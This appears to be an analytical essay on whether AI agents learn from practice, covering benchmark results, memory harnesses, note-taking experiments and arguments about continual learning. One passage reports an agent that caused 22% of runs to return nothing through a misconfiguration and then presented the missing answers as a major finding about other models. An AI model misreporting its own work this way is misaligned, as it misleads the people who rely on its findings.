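Most of the refusals are because Epoch AI wants to measure how models perform "out of the box", with little help from the harness. It accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't show the most they could learn. This is reasonable, since most users won't reorganise an agent's notes for it. But it means that a flat score doesn't show that a model is unable to improve. A model that fails to improve because its notes are disorganised has failed at the task as set, but it might still improve with a weekly reminder to tidy them.

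Settings that seem minor can matter a great deal. In August, Epoch AI reported a test in which it changed only the point at which the harness compacted, or summarised, the history. The lower setting triggered compaction at 250,000 tokens, and the higher one when the context was about 90% full.

| Model | Change in topline score with the lower setting (percentage points) | Change in objectives, out of 21 |
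|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

This one setting helped GPT-5.5 about as much as the original strategy guide did. No setting was best for every model, so using the same one for all of them would have put either GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 at a serious disadvantage.

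The table doesn't explain the flat scores in July, however. The original test used the lower setting, which was the better one for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The figures are also final scores, which don't measure the amount learned. If a setting raises the scores of the ten-game and two-game runs equally, the learning score stays the same.

### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports. The card let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. The best human player had used the same trick, but earlier models had played the card without realising its full potential. Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, called Astra's discovery "a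 creative way to break" the benchmark.

Whether this was learning depends on when Astra worked it out. It could have read the card's description before the first game and seen at once what the card made possible. That would be better reasoning from the start. Or it could have stumbled on the trick in its fourth game, written it down, and used it in the ninth and tenth. Both routes lead to the same perfect score. The learning score would tell them apart, because a fresh agent with two games would also use the trick in the first case but probably not in the second. With invented scores:

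| | Best of two games without practice | Best of last two after practice | Learning score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sees the trick immediately | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Discovers it through play | 11 | 21 | 10 |

The agent in the first row is the stronger player but gets the lower learning score. It has no room left to improve in this game, so the test can't show whether it would learn from experience in a harder one.

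In September, Epoch AI removed the card from the game and all the reference material because it wanted to measure a broad ability to learn, rather than whether a model can find "one weird trick". When it tested several other strong models without the card, their scores did not change significantly, so it considers the older results still comparable.

The ban restores headroom, but it also prevents the test from crediting an agent for finding the shortcut. Finding a shortcut that nobody pointed out is one of the most valuable things a new employee can do, and an agent that discovers one through practice has learned something. But such a discovery can overwhelm the score. An agent that finds the trick and learns nothing else gets full marks, while one that steadily improves its tactics in every game may gain only a few objectives. Epoch AI plans to test new models both with and without the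 card, which is better than only banning it, as long as the learning scores are reported separately.

### Models that improve with practice

By October 2026, the learning scores had begun to rise. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more objectives with ten games than with two "in one experimental setting", and that other frontier models gained 2 to 3. Epoch AI had also noticed that more capable models took better notes.

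Opus 5.5's gain of 5 objectives is impressive, at almost a quarter of the maximum score, but it calls for some caution. When a tester tries several settings and reports the one with the largest gain, luck has probably contributed to that gain. Since September there have been at least three settings: one agent without the powerful card, one agent with it, and a team of agents without it. The team has a lead agent with up to four helpers, which can play four games at once. Epoch AI added the team because agents kept repeating the same strategies. Playing in parallel may widen the search, but it leaves fewer chances to build on earlier lessons. If the team plays its eight practice games in two batches of four, the second batch can use lessons from the first, but games within a batch can't use each other's final results.

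Ou's later comparison, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) covered Neon's release on November 18, so the finding probably dates from the second half of November or early December.

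Ou calls these three models the first to improve substantially with practice, which doesn't fit well with the 5 objectives that Opus 5.5 had gained by October. That gain may have depended on its particular setting, or Ou may use a stricter standard for substantial improvement. Ou's claim also suggests that GPT-6 Astra, which came out earlier and isn't among the three, did not improve substantially with practice. If so, its high scores must have come mainly from playing well from the start. This is only indirect evidence, because practice may have mattered more before the ban.

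Whether models improve "almost as much as humans" also depends on how human learning is measured. If the measured human gains are too large because people experimented in their first games, the models may be closer to people than the comparison suggests, or even ahead. Starting scores matter too. Suppose that, out of 21 objectives, a person improves from 4 to 12 and an agent from 9 to 15. The person gains more objectives (8 against 6), but the agent gains a slightly larger share of the objectives it had left (50% against 47%). A fair comparison would include the starting scores and both kinds of gain.

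### From one null result to a claim about ability

A gain depends on at least four things: the model $m$, the harness $h$, the budget $b$ of practice and computing, and the task $\tau$. A null result is a statement about one combination of them:

$$G(m_0, h_0, b_0, \tau_0) \approx 0$$

To say that the model can't learn from experience is to make a much larger claim, that the gain stays near zero with the best harness and budget anyone could reasonably provide, and on most tasks:

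$$\max_{h,\,b}\; G(m_0, h, b, \tau) \approx 0 \quad \text{for most } \tau$$

A single clear gain disproves the larger claim, while a single null result barely supports it. Support grows as testers change one thing after another and still find nothing. EBR-bench had some of this support for the models of mid-2026:

| What to vary | What the testers tried | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of practice | 10, 18 and 30 games | Little or no benefit from more games |
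| Harness | Running code, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, in informal trials | No significant improvement in performance |
| Compaction | Two settings | Large changes in final scores for some models |
| Quality of notes | Two strategy guides | Better play, especially with the more specific guide |
| Task | The opening days of one game | No evidence about other tasks |

The first two rows make it harder to blame the July result on too little practice or an unusually poor harness, although informal trials can easily miss a moderate effect. The fourth row shows that useful knowledge existed and that the agents could apply some of it when someone else wrote it down. Together, these three rows support the claim that these models, left to explore and take notes by themselves, did not discover and use that knowledge.

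The harness row is the most doubtful, because a better harness can raise a score substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness. A few informal trials can't rule out a harness effect of that size.

Given the last row of the table, the July result should not be read as a finding about learning in general. Epoch AI went somewhat beyond its evidence when it interpreted flat scores on one game as a sign that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the kinds of material they saw in training. In the same month, *EdgeBench* reported steady improvement within single tasks, though its grader's scores and diagnoses may be easier to learn from than a long game with hidden objectives.

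The later gains also show that EBR-bench can detect learning. Laboratories often check a method with a positive control, a sample in which they know the effect is present. In July, EBR-bench had no such control because no model had ever improved at it, so a critic could reasonably suspect that its notes and compaction made learning impossible. That suspicion became hard to maintain once newer models improved under much the same arrangement. The earlier flat scores therefore probably reflected real weaknesses in the earlier models, although a more helpful harness might still have helped them improve somewhat.

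The control is imperfect because the test changed along with the models. After August 21, the instructions stated more clearly that the agent had to discover the 21 objectives, and in September the card was removed. Rerunning GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 under the current rules, with both ten games and two, would show how much of the change came from the models.

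## What it means for an agent to internalise experience

The models that began to improve at EBR-bench in late 2026 had frozen weights and relied on a folder of notes. Without the folder, they would play like beginners again. Whether such an agent has internalised its experience depends on what "internalise" means, and researchers who use the word, as Fu and colleagues do when discussing Trainee-Bench, seldom define it.

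### Five things behind a higher score

Suppose an office agent learns on Monday that it needs a manager's authorisation before it changes the company website, and it does better on Tuesday. At least five things could have contributed:

| What happened | A test that it passes | How the agent may fail the next test |
|---|---|---|
| It kept a record | Monday's correction is in its files on Tuesday | The harness never puts that file into the model's input |
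| It found the record again | The correction reaches the model when the website job returns | The model reads it and carries on as before |
| It obeyed the record | It asks for authorisation before changing the website | It changes the payroll system without asking, because the note covers only websites |
| It drew a general rule | It asks before any change that could disrupt other people's work | It stops asking once the tester deletes its notes |
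| Its weights changed lastingly | It still asks after the tester deletes its notes | It may ask only about websites, since a change in the weights can be narrow too |

An agent normally has to store a note and find it again before it can follow it, but its weights can change without any notes.

### Puzzles that return with new inputs

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) presents a test that can show where an agent gets stuck. It uses ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers from examples how to turn one coloured grid into another. An agent works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule appears eight times, sometimes after a gap of more than 100 puzzles, and always with a new input grid, so the agent can't reuse a stored answer. A label on each puzzle identifies its rule.

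Feedback costs the agent part of its budget. It can buy up to eight worked examples and submit up to eight wrong answers, at one unit each. If it buys $d$ examples and submits $w$ wrong answers, its charge is

$$c = \begin{cases} w + d & \text{if it solves the puzzle} \\ 16 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

An agent that requests three examples and makes one mistake before solving a puzzle uses 4 of its 16 units, or 25%. An agent that already knows the rule can solve the puzzle without using any units.

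After the 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze the agent and give it two more sets of 100, one with familiar rules and one with rules it has never met. They compare its average budget use $U$ with $U_0$, the budget use of the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle:

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

A saving $S$ of 50% means that memory halved the budget the agent used. The comparison with a wiped copy matters because the later puzzles happened to be harder. Models with no memory used 3 to 16 points more of their budget when a rule returned than when it first appeared.

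Lenton and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in three public harnesses. They told the model that rules would return with new inputs, that each puzzle would start a new conversation, and that feedback used up units. When the model itself decided what to keep, it saved at most 1.7 percentage points of the budget.

The three harnesses failed for different reasons. In prime-agent, an entry survives the end of a session only if the agent marks it as global, and in 600 sessions the agent never did. In openclaw, when the researchers asked the agent after every puzzle to save anything useful, it wrote between 47 and 84 notes per run, many named after a particular puzzle. But in 329 logged returns to a puzzle, it opened a note named after that puzzle only once.

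Hermes-agent, by contrast, loaded a stored skill on 524 of 525 returns, but most of what it loaded was general advice about solving puzzles, which saved almost nothing. At the lowest of three effort settings, it loaded notes about the specific puzzle on 46 returns. It solved only 52% of those, compared with 81% of the rest. The notes may not have caused the difference, since an agent may write more about puzzles it finds hard. The stored skills did change how the agent worked. At the same setting, it ran code 2.7 times per puzzle with its memory and 15.4 times without.

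The researchers work for a company that builds its own agent systems, and their set-up put two of the harnesses at some disadvantage. They disabled several prime-agent add-ons, including one for reviewing notes, and left openclaw's memory search unconfigured. When they corrected these faults in smaller reruns, the results did not clearly change.

Results improved greatly when the researchers instead told the agent to write a Python program for each rule, check it against the examples, store it under the puzzle's label and run it when the label returned. GPT-6 Luna then saved 62% to 72% on familiar rules in all three harnesses. Writing and checking programs helps even an agent that keeps nothing, so the researchers also tested the same instruction with the memory wiped. Compared with that version, keeping the programs saved 7.6 to 13.3 points of the budget.

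GPT-6 Luna could therefore use a memory well but hadn't identified what to store in it. The instruction supplied the most useful lesson in the test, much as a strategy guide does in EBR-bench.

### A rule for one puzzle and a rule for many

The puzzles with unfamiliar rules test whether anything the agent learned was more general. The table shows the savings of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, in several arrangements, some of which gave it help from a stronger model called GLM-5.3 Flash:

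| What Qwen3.5-9B had | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Stored examples, replayed automatically | 37% | −1% |
| One stored program per rule, run automatically | 65% | 3% |
| GLM's notes and programs, with instructions for using them | 34% | −5% |
| The same, with all of GLM's files in every prompt | 64% | 2% |
| Weights trained on GLM's replies | 57% | 29% |

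Only the trained weights clearly helped with new rules.

The fourth row also shows that an agent can find a good record and fail to follow it. In the last 50 puzzles of the stream, Qwen opened one of GLM's programs 30 times. The program gave the right answer in 27 of those cases, but Qwen solved only 17 of those 27. In two cases, Qwen had copied the puzzle incorrectly before running the program.

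To encourage more general lessons, Lenton and colleagues told GLM to build its programs from small, reusable functions. GLM wrote a library of 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 programs simply called one function containing the entire solution. Only one function served more than one program. The researchers then gave GLM 131 ready-made functions from the library behind the familiar puzzles. It used them in fewer than one in ten puzzles and saved nothing, so a lack of good functions can't be the whole explanation.

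Notes can sometimes contain a more general lesson. Over three runs, the notes GLM wrote without guidance saved it 8% on new rules (95% interval 3% to 12%). *ArcMemo* (2025) started its memory with hand-written solutions to 160 ARC puzzles and stored broader concepts drawn from solutions. Lenton and colleagues cite it as a case where such notes worked better than no memory.

### What Claude chooses to write down

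GPT-6 Luna had difficulty choosing what to store before seeing what would come next. This problem is also the subject of Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026). The company defines agent memory as knowledge Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions. The definition excludes changes to the weights, learning within one conversation and compaction, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed account from a Chinese technology outlet.

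In one experiment, Claude answered the database questions from Continual Learning Bench, saw the correct answer after each one and could write a note for later. Sonnet 4.6 wrote down scattered guesses that it had never tested. Opus 4.7 marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first model to record a failure, propose a cause, test that proposal and write down a rule with its evidence.

Newer models were also better at finding what they had written. Sonnet 5 read its notes before answering about 90% of the time, while Sonnet 4.6 did so less than half the time. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 when the researchers told it to read its notes first and test its guesses. But Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory when the researchers told them to record only failures.

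Anthropic also compared the notes of two models after about 10,000 steps of a Pokémon game. Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 had ten files and four badges. Fable 5 stored plans and tactics it had tested, and left out anything already on the screen. Sonnet 3.7 recorded every battle and item, and its records kept going out of date. At one point it used 17 steps to create six files and delete nine without making a move in the game. The comparison doesn't prove that better notes led to more badges, because Fable 5 is also a much stronger player. Giving each model the other's folder would help separate the two explanations.

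The company recommends "dreaming", in which a model reviews its notes between sessions, compares them with the full record and rewrites them. In one version, Claude builds a set of linked pages about a collection of documents. Agents with such pages met 87% of the grading criteria on a set of questions about company mergers, while agents that could only search met 73%. Most of the questions required combining several documents. In another task, Claude did not condense the documents, and its pages grew to 1.77 times their length.

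In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) reports that dreaming gave strong models no advantage over searching their raw logs. Kumar writes for Hatchery, a company with an interest in the question, but the result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.4 did better with original records than with rewritten lessons. A strong agent may not need to store a general rule if it can work the rule out from the records each time. A tester who looked only through such an agent's files would underestimate what it had learned.

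### Three hard cases

An agent may save its answer to a puzzle and submit it again when the puzzle returns unchanged. This counts as internalising experience if the definition requires only that experience improve performance, but not if the agent must learn a general rule. A single new input would distinguish this agent from one that had learned the rule.

A stored program is a harder case. Unlike any list of answers, it works for every input under its rule. But a harness can run the program automatically, without calling the model. If that counts as internalised experience, it belongs to the model and the harness together.

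**An agent that depends on a perfect notebook.** Kumar compares language models to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. Suppose an agent with such a notebook handles every job well, including jobs the notes don't mention, but falls back to its first-day level when a tester takes the notebook away. This agent has internalised nothing if learning has to be in the weights, but a great deal if the model and notebook form one system, in which case the tester has removed part of that system.

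Removing the notebook can't settle which definition is better, because both sides would predict the same fall.

An agent might be unable to state what it learned even though training changed its weights. Before training, Qwen solved 13 to 26 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in each run through the harness, and afterwards it solved 47 to 52. If it couldn't explain the difference, it would still have internalised its experience under any definition based on weights or performance, and would fail only a definition that required it to state the lesson.

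People often don't meet such a definition either. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner described a patient known as H.M., who could not form new conscious memories after brain surgery. Over three days he became steadily better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he didn't remember having done it before. It would be odd to say he had learned nothing. Qwen's failures when it had a correct program to read also suggest that being able to state a lesson doesn't guarantee good performance.

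A lesson stored as text is still useful to whoever supervises the agent. Lorica points out that people can inspect, correct and undo changes to an external memory more easily than changes to the model's weights.

### Must learning enter the weights?

The best argument for requiring a change in the weights is that it can help with work nobody foresaw. A note helps only if something brings it into the model's input and the model can work out how it applies, whereas the weights affect every response. Qwen's results fit this argument well. With all of GLM's files in its prompt, Qwen saved about as much on familiar rules as its trained version did, but only the trained version saved on new ones.

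The comparison was uneven, though, because training used 21,047 of GLM's replies, about 21 million tokens, while the files came to about 89,000 tokens. Some of the improvement also came from learning to operate the harness. In one run through the harness, the untrained Qwen solved 18 unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 31 in a simpler set-up without tools, partly because it often failed to write its actions in a readable form. The trained model solved 47 to 52, well above both figures, so it must have learned something about the puzzles as well.

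However, Qwen learned from a stronger model. When Lenton and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of its own attempts, progress stalled after a few early successes. Their results are good evidence that weights can hold general lessons, but weaker evidence that an agent in use can add those lessons to its weights from its own experience. Variety seems to help, as the same model's saving on new rules rose from 29% to 40% when it learned from two users at once, with 25 different rules each. Four users brought no further improvement. Xia and colleagues had also found that adding weight updates to written skills helped Kimi-K2.5 considerably over simulated weeks of office work.

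A defender of external memory can reply that storing a lesson in the weights doesn't make it general or lasting. Lenton and colleagues note that the strongest systems on ARC-AGI-1 adjust their weights for the puzzles at hand and then discard the adjustment. Qwen's own training is stored in an adapter, a separate file with a small set of additional weights. A tester can remove an adapter as easily as a notebook, so being removable can't be what makes a notebook external.

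The opposing position draws on *The Extended Mind* (1998) by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Denying this merely because the information is outside his skull would assume the point in dispute.

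Their argument doesn't cover every notebook. Otto relies on his constantly, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, and he accepted the information when he wrote it down. Many agents don't meet all these conditions. In prime-agent, GLM wrote rules in words for all 25 kinds of puzzle, but the harness displayed at most six entries, selected before the puzzle appeared. GLM had a relevant entry on 154 returns, but the harness displayed it on only 40 of them. GLM used 10.6% of its budget on those 40 returns and 23.7% on the others, almost as much as the 24.7% it used with its memory wiped. When GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction to keep one program per rule, it consulted the right program before doing anything else on 75% to 100% of returns, which is much closer to Otto's situation.

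Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that a close causal connection to a mind doesn't make an object part of that mind. This objection matters when testing agents. If GLM writes the notes and Qwen uses them, the combined system performs better although Qwen itself has learned nothing. Testing the combination would therefore give the wrong answer about what Qwen learned, though that may not matter to an employer who deploys the two together.

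People who hold the two positions disagree about what to call learning, but they can still agree on how an agent will perform on new work, which a tester can measure directly. Where the learning is stored matters when the employer changes part of the system. A new model can read the old notes, but it normally can't use an adapter trained for the previous model.

### Tests that go beyond a gain

Once a tester has found a gain by comparing the agent with a wiped copy, several interventions can show what the gain consists of.

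| Intervention after practice | If the advantage remains | If the score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the memory | The learning is in the weights, or the tester missed a store | The gain depended on the deleted memory |
| Corrupt one entry | The agent checked the entry or did not use it | The agent relied on the entry |
| Swap in another agent's memory | The other memory contains lessons that this agent can use | The lessons are missing, or this agent can't apply them |
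| Change names, figures and layout | The agent has more than a stored answer | It depended on surface details |
| Reverse the rule | The agent noticed the change, or had not been using the rule | It was following the old rule |
| Test again after a delay | The lesson lasted and the agent could still find it | Something overwrote the lesson or buried it |

Some harnesses make the first three easy. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that developers can export, share between agents and restore to earlier versions.

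**Deletion** is mainly a check on the experiment when the weights are frozen. If the agent keeps its advantage, it must have information stored elsewhere, perhaps in a temporary file. For example, 66 of the 15,692 puzzles in some of Lenton and colleagues' supposedly memoryless runs began with material from the previous puzzle because of a fault after restarts.

**Corrupting** an entry in the agent's memory shows whether the agent relies on it. Anthropic's Pokémon experiment came close to such a test by accident. Claude had recorded that a building was on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west. In a run with this note, Claude dropped back onto its earlier route three times and never reached the next city. After a dreaming session corrected the note, Claude went straight back to the mountain and reached the city. With only one run of each kind, the difference could be due to luck,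 or to other notes the session may have improved.

An agent that follows a corrupted note isn't necessarily careless. Suppose a stored rule in *Continual-ARC* is right with probability $p$, and that an agent with a wrong rule needs $k$ examples to work out the correct one. If it trusts the rule, it pays nothing when the rule is right and $1 + k$ when it is wrong. If it buys an example to check first, it pays 1 when the rule is right and $k$ when it is wrong, because the first example counts towards the $k$. Trusting the rule is cheaper when

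$$(1-p)(1+k) < p + (1-p)k, \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A tester who wants to know whether an agent can detect bad notes should therefore make mistakes more expensive than checks.

**Swapping** notes between models shows how much of the learning is in the notes and how much depends on the reader. GLM's unguided notes saved GLM 25% on familiar rules over three runs. Notes that GLM wrote in the same way saved Qwen 6%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Qwen also had trouble operating the harness, so the 6% may understate how useful the notes were. In the bank experiment by Tablan and colleagues, by contrast, Mistral Large and Sonnet 5 each benefited from the other's memory, so more of the useful information must have been in the records.

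**Changing the surface** can involve more than a new input grid. Lenton and colleagues keep the puzzle's label constant, so that remembering a rule doesn't also require recognising it, but a tester could assign new labels after practice. The agent would then need to buy at least one example, because the same grid can belong to puzzles with different rules. An agent that recognised the rule from that example and ran the right program would have learned when its knowledge applies, while one that started again would have learned only to associate a program with a label.

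Reversing the rule should temporarily worsen the performance of an agent that was using it. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a study in which, after the facts changed, an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The number of further attempts an agent needs to catch up measures how well it can revise what it learned.

**Delay** affects notes and weights differently. Notes saved in a file don't degrade over time, and GLM's notes did no worse when puzzles with the same rule were spread out. Its saving on familiar rules was 26% when all the puzzles with one rule came in a row, and 38% when puzzles with different rules came in random order. A longer delay could still harm an agent with notes if newer entries crowd out the one it needs. In the weights, later training can overwrite earlier lessons. Qwen's training reduced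 that risk by reusing all the earlier puzzles at every update. A company that has to delete its users' data may be unable to do this.

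## Whether improvement with experience is an adequate test of agentic capability

An employer may not mind whether an agent keeps its lessons in a notebook or in its weights, but will want to know what a low gain implies about the agent as a whole. One way of reading it depends on this argument:

1. A capable agent must be able to improve at unfamiliar work.
2. The gain in a two-phase test measures that ability.
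3. So an agent with a low gain has low agentic capability.

Agentic capability means how well an agent completes work that takes many steps, choosing its own actions and recovering from its own mistakes, given a stated harness, budget and amount of human help. The definition leaves out learning because including it would make the first premise true by definition.

Improvement is not a sufficient sign of capability, because an agent that goes from 5% to 15% has improved and is still bad at the job. It could be a necessary part of capability, so that no agent could be capable without it. Or it could be a useful predictor, which makes forecasts of an agent's later work more accurate but allows exceptions. The argument requires improvement to be necessary, though a useful predictor is enough for an employer choosing between two agents.

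### The case that capable agents must learn

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that language models can't do ordinary jobs because they lack continual learning. He spent about a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated their work five out of ten. He was more bothered that he couldn't make them better. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what the audience liked, but a model lost whatever it had learned about his taste when the session ended.

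Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student plays until the first mistake and then leaves, and the teacher writes instructions for the next one. No student will learn to play by reading the instructions, however good they become. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work.

In December 2025 he put the point as a dilemma, which *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reproduces. AI companies were paying to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job. If they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, is not close, because people don't need to practise in advance every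 program they might one day use.

The saxophone comparison fits some kinds of work better than others. A student can't play the saxophone just by reading another student's instructions, but an agent can run a program it wrote in an earlier session. GPT-6 Luna saved more than half its budget on familiar puzzles this way. Patel allows for this when he expects text summaries to work better in software than elsewhere. His argument is still strong for knowledge that is much harder to write down, such as why a paragraph sounds wrong.

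François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, reaches a similar position from a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it had built in), its experience, and how far the tasks require it to generalise. In simplified form,

$$\text{intelligence} \sim \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

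On this view, skill alone is weak evidence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data. Chollet calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence".

This gives the first premise less support than it might seem to. Chollet defines intelligence, but an employer who wants the accounts audited needs to know about skill. A two-phase gain also doesn't measure intelligence as he defines it. Suppose two agents both improve from 40% to 60% after a day in the office, but one of them had already trained on thousands of simulated office days. Their gains are equal, but by Chollet's measure the other agent is far more intelligent because it needed much less preparation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, also points out that his definition doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals,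 which an agent often has to do.

### What agents achieve without learning between jobs

Some of the disagreement arises because "improve" can mean two things. An agent can get better at a job while doing it, or it can do the next job better because it did the last one, as Patel's editors do.

GPT-6 Astra's work on prime numbers required it to solve an unfamiliar problem, but not to remember anything from one job to the next. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra then helped to lower it to 186. Nobody had done this before, so the problem was clearly unfamiliar, and the result would be just as valuable if Astra had remembered nothing from earlier jobs and forgotten this one afterwards.

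The argument works only if "improve" has the same meaning in both premises, and no single meaning makes both convincing. If it means improving within a job, the first premise is easy to accept, but a two-phase test hardly measures that ability, because an agent could get better during each of the two days and still start the second no better than it started the first. If it means improving between jobs, the test measures the right thing, but the first premise becomes doubtful.

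Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who agreed with much of Patel's essay, disputed this part of it. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) website, he wrote that a lack of on-the-job learning is not what limits AI at most useful tasks. In programming, for example, the agents of mid-2025 could not match a person who had three hours, usually because they were poor agents or got confused. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went further in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He argued that models stuck at 2025 levels, with no continual learning, would still transform the economy as people built their work around what the models could do.

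Later results mostly favour Greenblatt. The Remote Labor Index gives agents complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter, the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8. The index counts successful projects and doesn't measure improvement from one project to the next, so the increase was in the agents' level of performance. But Fable 5 still failed about five projects out of six, and the results don't rule out that it failed some of them because it couldn't learn what the client wanted.

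Broad training can also replace a good deal of practice. Stewart describes Epoch AI's tests on the strategy video game Slay the Spire, in which Astra won 98% of games at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, so the models' training data contained a lot about it. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel, which came out only in 2026. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier and the best human players win about 95% of games there. Still, they make it unlikely that Astra was relying only on training data about the first game.

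Patel's dilemma assumes that training in particular skills is worth little unless it covers every skill. A reader who commented on his December essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website suggested that training on enough different environments might instead teach a model how to learn. The reader proposed testing this by seeing whether models with more of this training pick up new tasks faster once they are in use.

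A longer context is another partial substitute. If an employer can put the whole handbook and a year of past reports into the model's input, the agent has less to learn by trial and error. OpenAI tests how well a model finds the right one of eight nearly identical items in a long text. On texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. But finding an item is easier than working out from a year of reports what the finance director dislikes, and the handbook and reports leave out anything nobody has written down.

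How much learning matters therefore depends on the job, and above all on how long it lasts. Suppose agent A completes 90% of the required steps every day and never improves. Agent B starts at 60% and gains five points a day until it reaches 95% on the eighth day. By then B has fallen behind by a total of 105 points, and it makes up five a day from the eighth day on:

$$30 + 25 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 105 = 21 \times 5$$

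B catches up with A after 28 days, so A is more capable for a one-week job and B for a one-year job. Learning between jobs is necessary for capability only when the work lasts a long time and depends on things that neither training nor a handbook could provide.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether agents could do its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data centre research and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees.

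Hong and colleagues still count a score of 65% as a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones.

In a follow-up that included newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capability.

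The test can't show that the models lack what Patel said they lacked. An agent with one attempt and no feedback has no chance to learn from experience, so its score measures only how well it performed on that attempt. The individual mistakes are more informative, but they support different conclusions. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about those models. A careful researcher would have noticed the problem on their first day in the job, so the mistake looks more like poor judgement than a lack of practice.

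Fable 5.1's mistake in graphic design is closer to Patel's complaint. It had many examples of Epoch AI's style and still drew a cluttered chart, while the human designer's was clean and simple. Perhaps a few rounds of comments would have fixed this. A tester could find out by giving the agent the designer's corrections and asking for a different chart a day later, once with its notes and once without.

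One task did pass from people to AI. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The model was already good enough at the task when Epoch AI started using it, so it didn't have to learn anything from Epoch AI.

### An expert with nothing left to gain

The second premise, that gain measures the ability to improve, is doubtful for both very strong and weak agents. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A two-phase test on those tasks could not show any gain, but that would not be a sign of low ability. A weak agent can gain twenty points by learning where the files are.

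*Intelligence as Useful Structure* describes the difference in terms borrowed from physics. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines the efficiency of learning as

$$I_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\Delta C_u}{W_{\text{diss}}}$$

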